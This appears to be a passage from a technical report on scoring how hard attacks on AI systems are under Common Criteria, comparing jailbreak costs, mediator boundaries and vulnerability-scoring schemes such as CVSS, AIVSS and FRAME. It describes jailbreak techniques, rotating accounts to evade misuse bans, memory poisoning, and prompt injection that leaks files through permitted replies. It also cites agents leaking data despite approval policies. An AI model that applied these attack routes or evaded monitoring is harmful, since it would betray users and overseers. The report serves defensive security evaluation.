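| Target | Expert's time | Points for time | Points for expertise | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier model, biological misuse | 10 minutes | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Model released six months later, biological misuse | over 7 hours | 0 | 6 | 6 |
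| GPT-5.5, cyber misuse | 6 hours | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Attacking the second model took about 40 times as much effort as attacking the first, but both score the same on the time factor because each attack took less than a day. The scale is too coarse to track progress here. Finer steps within the first day would rank the models better, but they shouldn't change the verdict, since a Basic attacker with the necessary skill could still carry out a seven-hour attack. Under these conditions, an attack by an expert reaches 10 points only if it takes more than two weeks.

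Although UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, this doesn't raise the product's rating. A layman who took three months would score 10, but the evaluator uses the expert's score of 6 because it is lower.

Results for one type of request also can't be used to rate resistance to another. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. If a Security Target included resistance to both, the 10-minute attack would determine the rating. Open models are even easier to jailbreak, by a factor of 15 according to Davies.

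The measured hours may leave out some of the work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's team using a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts to one model until its safeguards failed. If an outsider would have to build such a tool first, the rating should include that time. A month of development would raise the total from 6 to 10. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. If a working version became public, a proficient person might be enough, and the total would instead fall to 3 or 4.

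Sending thousands of prompts can also get an attacker caught. OpenAI restricts or bans accounts that show signs of misuse, so an attacker may use up several accounts before finding a jailbreak. If the evaluator counts accounts the same way as samples, needing 10 to 99 accounts adds 4 points for window of opportunity and raises the total from 6 to 10. Catching attackers early could therefore raise the score more than making the jailbreak take a few hours longer. Early detection helps less against prompt injection, because the attacker can rehearse on a separate account and the final misuse happens on the victim's account.

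Jailbreaks also affect the scores of AI-assisted attacks on other products. The attack on the password appliance scored 4 when a proficient person ran a cooperative agent. If an expert had to jailbreak the agent first, the expertise score would rise from 3 to 6 and the total to 7, still too low for any AVA_VAN level.

### Jailbreaks priced in dollars

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, measured the effort of jailbreaking a model in money. It broke jailbreaks down into 67 techniques, such as role-play, false authority and encoded text, and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts put together. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas.

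| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which adds that anyone can find some of the techniques in about 15 minutes of searching.

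On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert combinations worked, compared with 6% of the random ones. Expertise therefore saves an attacker time and queries, but an attacker can manage without it at $58 per jailbreak. A proficient person who assembled a similar toolkit within a week would score 4. The cost adds no points, because the generic table has no row for money apart from equipment.

The zeros for the other two models are harder to interpret. Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to its launch, some within hours. OpenAI may have fixed those before FAR.AI's tests, but the two groups also used different methods. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, the kind that beat the 12 defences. The $14,000 estimate applies only to a search like FAR.AI's, so an evaluator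 can't use it as the minimum cost of breaking GPT-5.6.

### Points for what the testers knew

UK AISI's experts often know more than an outsider could. When the institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some protections so that the testers could probe others separately. Such information would probably count as sensitive knowledge, which scores 7 points. A jailbreak that took an expert a few hours and could not be done without the information would score 13, enough for AVA_VAN.2. If only a few individuals at the developer had the information, the total would be 17, enough for AVA_VAN.3.

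The evaluator should also rate the attack for an expert without the inside information, as in the smartcard rule for open samples. An outsider who took up to two months would score 7 for time and 6 for expertise, which again totals 13. The inside information therefore raises the final score above 13 only if outsiders would need more than two months. Nobody seems to have measured how long they would need, although a laboratory could do so by giving one team the documents and another only an ordinary account.

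GPT-6 Astra may be the strongest candidate for a higher score. Four private testing organisations had extra access and feedback on which safeguard had blocked them, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and the company then added protections. One part of this testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours just to run the target model. A rating can't use that total as elapsed time because it covers a whole programme of searches, not the work behind any one jailbreak.

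### Certifying a boundary around the model

The short-term strategy in the 2026 conference talk is to keep the language model out of the security functions. A developer could then certify a product without showing how well its model resists attack. The ICCC abstract describes the model as an untrusted component inside a trusted boundary, with deterministic "mediators" between the model and everything that matters. The presenters aimed for EAL 2, a standard package of assurance requirements that includes AVA_VAN.2.

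In the email assistant, the model could propose a message but not send it. A mediator written in ordinary program code would hold the password to the mail server and check each proposal against fixed rules, such as allowing internal files to go only to company addresses. The evaluator can then assume that the attacker already controls the model. Under ADV_ARC, the requirement for a sound security architecture, the developer must show that the model can't bypass the mediator or tamper with it. The laboratory tests the mediator like any other software.

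The following scores use invented inputs. The weak model follows a simple injection, while an expert needs a month to fool the strong model. An expert needs another month to find a flaw in the mediator. The attacker has a copy of the product to practise on, so the remaining factors score 0.

| Product | What the attacker needs | Time | Expertise | Total | Highest AVA_VAN level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
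| Weak model, no boundary | a simple injection | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Strong model, no boundary | an adapted injection | 4 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Weak model inside a boundary | a simple injection and a flaw in the mediator | 4 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Strong model inside a boundary | an adapted injection and a flaw in the mediator | 7 | 6 | 13 | 2 |

The boundary raises the weak product from 0 points to 10, all from the mediator. Adding the strong model brings only 3 more points, which does not raise the level. An evaluator who treated fooling models and breaking software as strictly different fields could rate the last attack "multiple experts", which would give 15 points and AVA_VAN.3. The strong model's own 10 points are also less dependable, because they disappear if somebody publishes the injection. Publishing a flaw in the mediator would have the same effect, but the developer can correct a line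 of code more reliably than a model's behaviour.

The mediator's rules have to cover every way data can leave. If they also allow the assistant to reply to whoever sent an email, an attacker can inject an instruction to include the file in the reply. The rules permit that reply, so the attack works without breaking the mediator, and the weak product scores 0 again.

Not every check is a boundary. A detector can be deterministic, always giving the same answer to the same text, and still let attacks through. The four detectors that Nasr and colleagues attacked were trained models, and attackers found text that got past them. A mediator is useful because its rules are simple enough for an evaluator to check.

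Telling a model to ask for permission doesn't guarantee that it will. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when to get the user's approval. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, the policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 3.4% to 3.0%. GPT-6 Astra's rate of data leaks was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The tests show that a model can fail to follow such a policy, but they mostly used ambiguous tasks, so they don't measure resistance to an attacker. Program code that blocks all sending until the user presses a button would enforce the approval requirement, and an attacker would then have to trick the user as well as the model.

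### Requirements for probabilistic outputs

A boundary can control an assistant's actions, but it can hardly ensure that what the assistant writes is true. For example, an injected email could make the assistant falsely tell an employee that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the message would pass through the mediator as an ordinary summary. Jailbreaks pose the same problem, because no short list of rules can separate a dangerous chemistry answer from a harmless one. If a developer wants a certificate to cover false or dangerous answers, the evaluator has to test the model as well.

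The presenters' long-term route, packages of requirements for probabilistic outputs, applies here. The abstract gives no example, but one requirement might be that an attacker with a given attack potential can't make the assistant state false payment details in more than a set share of cases.

Such a requirement would need to specify how the laboratory attacks as well as the permitted success rate. Against one of the 12 defences, the fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adapted attack succeeded 96% of the time, so the defence would have passed a 5% limit with the first and failed with the second. The package should therefore require adapted attacks and set a minimum amount of expert time and number of queries.

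A developer could combine the two routes by using a boundary for sending files and making payments, and probabilistic requirements for the remaining text. For most agents, the boundary seems the better place to start because evaluators can apply it under the existing standard.

### How tools, memory and permissions change the rating

An agent can act as well as answer, and each tool it uses to read outside content gives an attacker another way in. AISI Japan lists the ability to plant reference data as the attacker's basic requirement for a prompt injection that compromises a whole system. How hard that is depends on where the agent reads. These are plausible ratings for window of opportunity:

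| What the agent reads | How the attacker gets text there | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public web pages or incoming email | publishes a page or sends a message | 0 |
| Support tickets | opens a customer account | 0–1 |
| An internal wiki | gets an employee's account or breaks in | 4–10 |

If the attacker has to break in first, the rating must also include the time and skill that takes. A developer can therefore raise the score by limiting what the agent reads, without improving the model. But the evaluator has to trace the content to its source, because an internal wiki offers little protection if another agent fills it with summaries of customers' emails.

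Memory lets an injection outlast the session in which the agent first read it. An attacker who gets a false instruction into an agent's stored notes needs access only once, and the instruction may take effect weeks later, when the agent is handling more valuable data. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that research teams presented within ten days in July 2026. The evaluator should treat the wait before the instruction takes effect like the wait in the poisoning example.

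Monitoring can shorten the time an attacker has. OpenAI's system for external users can pause a conversation when an agent appears to act outside its instructions, but it runs while the agent is acting, and the company acknowledges that harm can occur before the system intervenes. An evaluator therefore shouldn't rate the window as "none" just because monitoring is present. The laboratory would have to run the attack with monitoring switched on and see whether the file gets out before the system pauses the conversation.

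Ready-made tools lower the expertise score for these attacks, as they do for others. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing such tools for use against agents. One malicious web page can affect every agent that reads it, but the generic table has no row for the number of victims.

An agent's permissions mainly determine how much harm a successful attack does. The same hidden instruction might make one agent reveal a lunch appointment and another pay a false invoice, and both attacks score 0. Removing a permission raises the score only if the attacker then needs another flaw to reach the same goal. If the invoice agent can prepare payments but the bank's software requires a code from a second device to release them, the attacker must also get that code, and the rating covers the whole attack. Otherwise, the developer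 should account for the difference in harm in the risk assessment, which should lead to a higher AVA_VAN level for the agent that handles money.

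## Other scores proposed for attacks on AI

Most of the other scores proposed for attacks on AI are meant to help security teams decide what to fix first, so they combine how easy an attack is with how much harm it does. Attack potential leaves out harm, so the same attack can rank high on one scale and low on another without either rating being wrong.

### Four conventional scores applied to 56 attacks

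In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested whether general security scores suit attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injections, model extraction and poisoning. They rated each attack with four scoring systems, one of them from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security.

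| System | Main inputs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVSS | how the attacker reaches the flaw, obstacles, technical harm | 0 to 10 |
| DREAD | damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users, discoverability | average of five scores out of 10 |
| OWASP risk rating | the attackers' skill and motivation, ease of attack, technical and business harm | likelihood combined with impact |
| SSVC | existing exploits, scope for automation, harm to the system and the public | how urgently to respond |

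Three language models proposed a value for every factor. Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged the three values and checked the reasoning. For numerical factors, they calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) within each type of attack. For factors with named categories, they used entropy, which is zero when every attack falls into the same category.

Most factors hardly varied across the 56 attacks. Four of DREAD's five factors had coefficients of variation of around 10%. In CVSS, 55 attacks had the attack vector "network", and in SSVC, 53 had a published proof of concept. The most informative CVSS factor was attack complexity, which is the closest to attack potential. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that the existing scores can't distinguish these attacks properly and suggested additions, including success rates.

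The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Averaging three models' ratings tends to reduce variation by itself, because it pulls the ratings towards the middle. The models were also unreliable when using SSVC. In a check against nine conventional flaws with published ratings, their SSVC ratings matched on every factor for only one flaw, compared with seven for CVSS. The final scores can also vary more than the separate factors suggest. For example, the CVSS scores of the eight poisoning attacks ranged from 5.3 (medium) to 9.3 (critical).

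The skill factor in the OWASP risk rating describes the people likely to attack, and a more skilled group raises the likelihood. Mansour Bahar and Wazan instead take a high value to mean that the attack requires skill. Under that interpretation, a harder attack gets a higher risk score, which is the opposite of what an evaluator would want.

They didn't test attack potential, which would probably also give many of these attacks similar scores, since the jailbreaks rated earlier all scored 3 or 6. Similar scores matter less for certification, which only needs to put each attack on the correct side of a threshold, than for a team ranking 56 problems.

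### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP has developed a separate AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents. The current version is 0.8, which Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced on 19 March 2026. It starts from a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and adds an "uplift" for features of the agent that could make the damage worse:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

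AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum covers ten features, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1:

- acting without human approval
- access to powerful tools
- control through natural language
- use of information about its surroundings
- unpredictable behaviour
- decisions that nobody can trace
- memory that lasts between sessions
- changing identities or permissions
- working with other agents
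- modifying itself

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a proof of concept exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP sets the first two values close together partly because attackers' AI agents can turn a proof of concept into a working attack. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection.

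In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the database that a public-relations AI agent retrieves information from, so that the agent leaks company data. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8, and the agent's features add up to 7.5. The uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06, which gives an AIVSS score of 8.9.

Part of that score is debatable. OWASP gives the agent a full point for self-modification because it retrieves poisoned information. But OWASP's definition reserves the full point for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or that generate or execute code. Scoring self-modification 0 would reduce the total to 8.4, which is still in the "high" band.

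An earlier draft, OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, multiplied nine AI-specific measures together, each between 0 and 1. Nine medium ratings of 0.5 gave a product of 0.002, and a single 0 made the whole product 0. The new formula avoids this by adding the features, but it pushes nearly every score towards the top of the scale. On an agent whose features add up to 7.5, flaws with CVSS scores of 4 and 8 come out at 8.4 and 9.5, so a gap of 4 points shrinks to 1.1.

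The ten examples show the same effect. Their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and span all four severity bands, but their AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven critical and three high. OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so seven of its ten examples share the top rank. A team choosing what to fix would often learn more from the CVSS score and the list of features than from the combined score.

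AIVSS accounts for attacker effort only through CVSS and the threat multiplier. The formula doesn't measure whether an attack takes a day or six months. The conversion from CVSS to attack potential described earlier can't supply this information, because it uses CVSS 3.1 and AIVSS requires CVSS 4.0.

### Severity scales for jailbreaks

Jailbreaks have their own scales. Anthropic has published an early draft of one for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, with levels from 0 to 4. Assessors add up scores on four axes:

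| Axis | The score is higher when |
| --- | --- |
| Capability gain | the output takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | the technique works on more tasks or targets |
| Ease of weaponization | turning the technique into an attack takes less effort and less skill with language models |
| Discoverability | the technique is public or easy to find |

A jailbreak with no capability gain is at level 0 whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

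Ease of weaponization and discoverability resemble attack potential with the direction reversed. Capability gain works differently. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak is at level 0. Better public tools make a jailbreak less important on Anthropic's scale because attackers no longer need it, whereas in an attack-potential rating they make the attack easier and the product's result worse.

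*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, has proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 for ranking jailbreaks by how many models and vendors they affect, how many subjects they work on and how dangerous the output is. The 0DIN score omits effort, so it can't replace an attack-potential rating, even approximately.

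### Ranking the threats to one system

Some methods start from a particular machine learning system and rank the attacks its owner should worry about. In 2021, Ron Bitton and colleagues published one for production systems. It uses the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare attributes two at a time. If they judge the attacker's knowledge three times as important as the time required, those two attributes get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. An attack's score is the weighted sum of its ratings. Like the points in the Common Criteria table, the weights come from opinion, but a reader can trace them to specific judgments and check whether an expert's comparisons contradict one another.

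A 2023 method used attack trees to assess evasion attacks, which alter a model's input to get a wrong output. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath, divided into smaller steps. If the attacker can choose between routes, the easiest one determines the goal's difficulty. For the file-checking gateway, one branch would be fooling both the filter and the model, at 11 points, and another would be using a password-protected archive, at 1 point, so the goal scores 1. If the attacker needs several steps, the evaluator rates them together, as with the four-part attack on Qualcomm's TEE.

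*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) automates most of this kind of assessment. The system's owner first chooses a type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, then completes a questionnaire. A language model adapts the questions to the system beforehand, so the owner needn't be an expert in attacks on AI. The answers describe the system and give scores from 0 to 1 for how easily that attacker could meet the conditions for an attack and how much harm a loss of privacy, integrity or availability would cause.

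FRAME then matches the answers to a list of attacks, each linked to the conditions it needs and the harm it does. It estimates success rates from a database of published experiments on similar systems, then ranks the attacks by the risk score it calculates for each. Shapira and colleagues tried it on six systems, including an email security product and one that scores feedback from online shoppers, and report that the results agreed closely with experts' analysis.

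Two of its features would be useful in certification. It assesses one type of attacker at a time, similar to how each AVA_VAN level assumes a fixed attacker, and it uses success rates, which the generic table lacks. But the rates come from other people's experiments, and the results on traffic-sign systems and language-model defences show that published rates can be much too high or much too low for a given product.

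The experts' agreement is also limited evidence, because their knowledge may have the same gaps as the literature. A developer who wants a certificate has a reason to answer the questionnaire favourably. FRAME therefore seems better suited to choosing which attacks a laboratory should try than to deciding whether the product passes.

### Hub France IA's indicator of technical ease

The scheme closest to attack potential is in Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), a guide that the French AI association wrote with the cybersecurity organisation Campus Cyber. It has separate indicators for impact and technical ease. The five criteria for technical ease correspond almost exactly to the five factors:

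| Hub France IA | Attack potential |
| --- | --- |
| Time spent | Elapsed time |
| Resources | Equipment |
| Expertise | Expertise |
| Knowledge | Knowledge of the TOE |
| Access | Window of opportunity |

Impact covers availability, integrity, confidentiality and reliability. Scoring it separately from difficulty lets a reader distinguish an easy attack that does little harm from a difficult one that does a lot. AIVSS gives a single number, which can obscure this difference.

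The guide includes fact sheets on the main attacks, arranged by stage of an AI system's life, from planning to disposal. Evaluators can conveniently start their list of attack scenarios from these sheets, but a rating for a general type of attack can't replace one for a specific product, as the different scores for the patch attack showed.

### One attack under three scores

OWASP's poisoned-database example can also be scored with the generic attack-potential table, with some assumptions. If a proficient employee needs a week to find wording that the agent will retrieve and repeat, the attack gets 1 point for time and 3 for expertise. If only one team knows how the database works, that adds 7 points. The need to get an account that can change the database makes the window of opportunity "moderate", which adds 4. Standard equipment adds nothing, so the total is 15.

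Ranking it requires other attacks for comparison, so the table below adds two more of OWASP's examples. In the first, an outsider injects an instruction that makes an agent infect internal systems. This scores 0 if a layman can do it in minutes, like the attack on the email assistant. In the second, an attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goal so that it gives inaccurate answers. This scores 10 if it takes an expert a month. Rank 1 means the easiest attack for attack potential and the most severe for the other two scores.

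| Attack | Attack potential | CVSS | AIVSS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injected instruction infects internal systems | 0 (rank 1) | 9.4 (rank 1) | 9.9 (rank 1) |
| Poisoned database leaks company data | 15 (rank 3) | 5.8 (rank 2) | 8.9 (rank 2) |
| Gradual change to an assistant's goal | 10 (rank 2) | 2.1 (rank 3) | 7.1 (rank 3) |

The last two attacks change places because they differ in harm. Poisoning the database is harder, but OWASP rates its damage to the agent's integrity as high, and the damage from the inaccurate answers as low. AIVSS keeps the CVSS order but puts both attacks in the "high" band, so a user who follows OWASP's advice would treat them as equally urgent.

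An evaluator at AVA_VAN.3 would fail a product because of the 10-point attack and could list the 15-point one as a residual vulnerability. The company that runs the two agents might sensibly fix the database first, especially if it has just dismissed someone from the team that maintains the database.

DREAD would also give the database attack a fairly low priority. Mansour Bahar and Wazan scored a similar attack, retrieval poisoning, at 5.8, the lowest of their eight poisoning attacks. Its lowest mark was for discoverability. DREAD ranks a flaw as less urgent if it is hard to discover, and attack potential counts the work of discovery as part of the effort, so the two scores agree here for much the same reason.

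These differences suggest using each score for a different decision:

| Decision | Suitable method |
| --- | --- |
| Does the product withstand an attacker of a given strength? | attack potential |
| Which flaws in our agents should we fix first? | CVSS, with AIVSS's list of agent features |
| How urgently should we respond to a cyber jailbreak? | Anthropic's scale |
| Which attacks should we test on our machine learning system? | FRAME, or Hub France IA's fact sheets |
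| Which published flaws does AI make easier to exploit? | Graph of Effort |

Only attack potential has thresholds that correspond to AVA_VAN levels. A developer can't use a low AIVSS or FRAME score as evidence for a certificate, although either score could help the developer decide which level to request.

### Whether one number is enough

Schröder and Breier object to using a single number, so they keep four separate values for the attacker's effort. Their objection also applies to attack potential, because adding points treats unlike things as interchangeable at a fixed rate. In the generic table, sensitive inside information adds 7 points, the same as up to two months of work. That may be about right for one product and badly wrong for another. OWASP warns that the distance between two AIVSS scores doesn't measure a difference in real harm, and that users shouldn't average the scores.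 The levels in the attack-potential table are also ordered categories, so their sum is a convention, not a measurement.

AI makes the exchange rate a more serious problem, because attacks with the same total can depend on AI to very different degrees. Here are two invented ones:

| Factor | Long analysis | Inside information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | four months: 13 | two weeks: 2 |
| Expertise | proficient: 3 | expert: 6 |
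| Knowledge of the TOE | public: 0 | sensitive: 7 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0 | easy: 1 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | standard: 0 |
| Total | 16 | 16 |
| Total if AI cuts the work to a week and a proficient person can do it | 4 | 12 |

Without AI, a product vulnerable to either attack can meet AVA_VAN.3. With AI, a product vulnerable to the long analysis fails at every level, while one vulnerable to the other attack can still meet AVA_VAN.2. A reader could predict this difference from the factor values, but not from the first total of 16.

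Scoring attacks in money would at least give the sum a real unit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts a price on jailbreaks, and a laboratory could price an expert's time or a rented microscope in the same way. The rest of the table would be harder to price, because secret design documents have no market price, and neither does access to a model that its developer won't sell to attackers. A cost threshold would also need regular revision as AI gets cheaper.

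The usual reply to the objection is that a certification body has to decide pass or fail. That requires a rule, but the rule doesn't have to be a sum. Publishing four values and leaving the decision to the evaluator would be a poor alternative, because two laboratories could then reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence.

A scheme could instead set a limit for each factor. For example, it could assume an attacker with at most a month, expert skill, sensitive information, easy access and standard equipment, and fail the product if an attack stays within all five limits. The inside-information attack would then defeat the product, but the long analysis would not. This rule would exclude some easy attacks, such as one that takes a layman five weeks with public information and scores only 7. Because attackers can trade time for skill, the scheme would need several sets of limits for each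 level, such as a month for an expert and six months for a layman. With enough sets, it would be close to the points table.

The smartcard table already mixes the two approaches, because a "not practical" entry overrides the sum. A scheme concerned about AI could add a rule in the other direction, for example that at least 4 of the points must come from knowledge, access or equipment before a product can meet AVA_VAN.3. The long analysis gets no points from these factors, so a product vulnerable to it would no longer reach that level. Such a rule would be easier to agree on than a new set of points, but the scheme would have to review it regularly because reverse engineering with AI can also replace some inside information.
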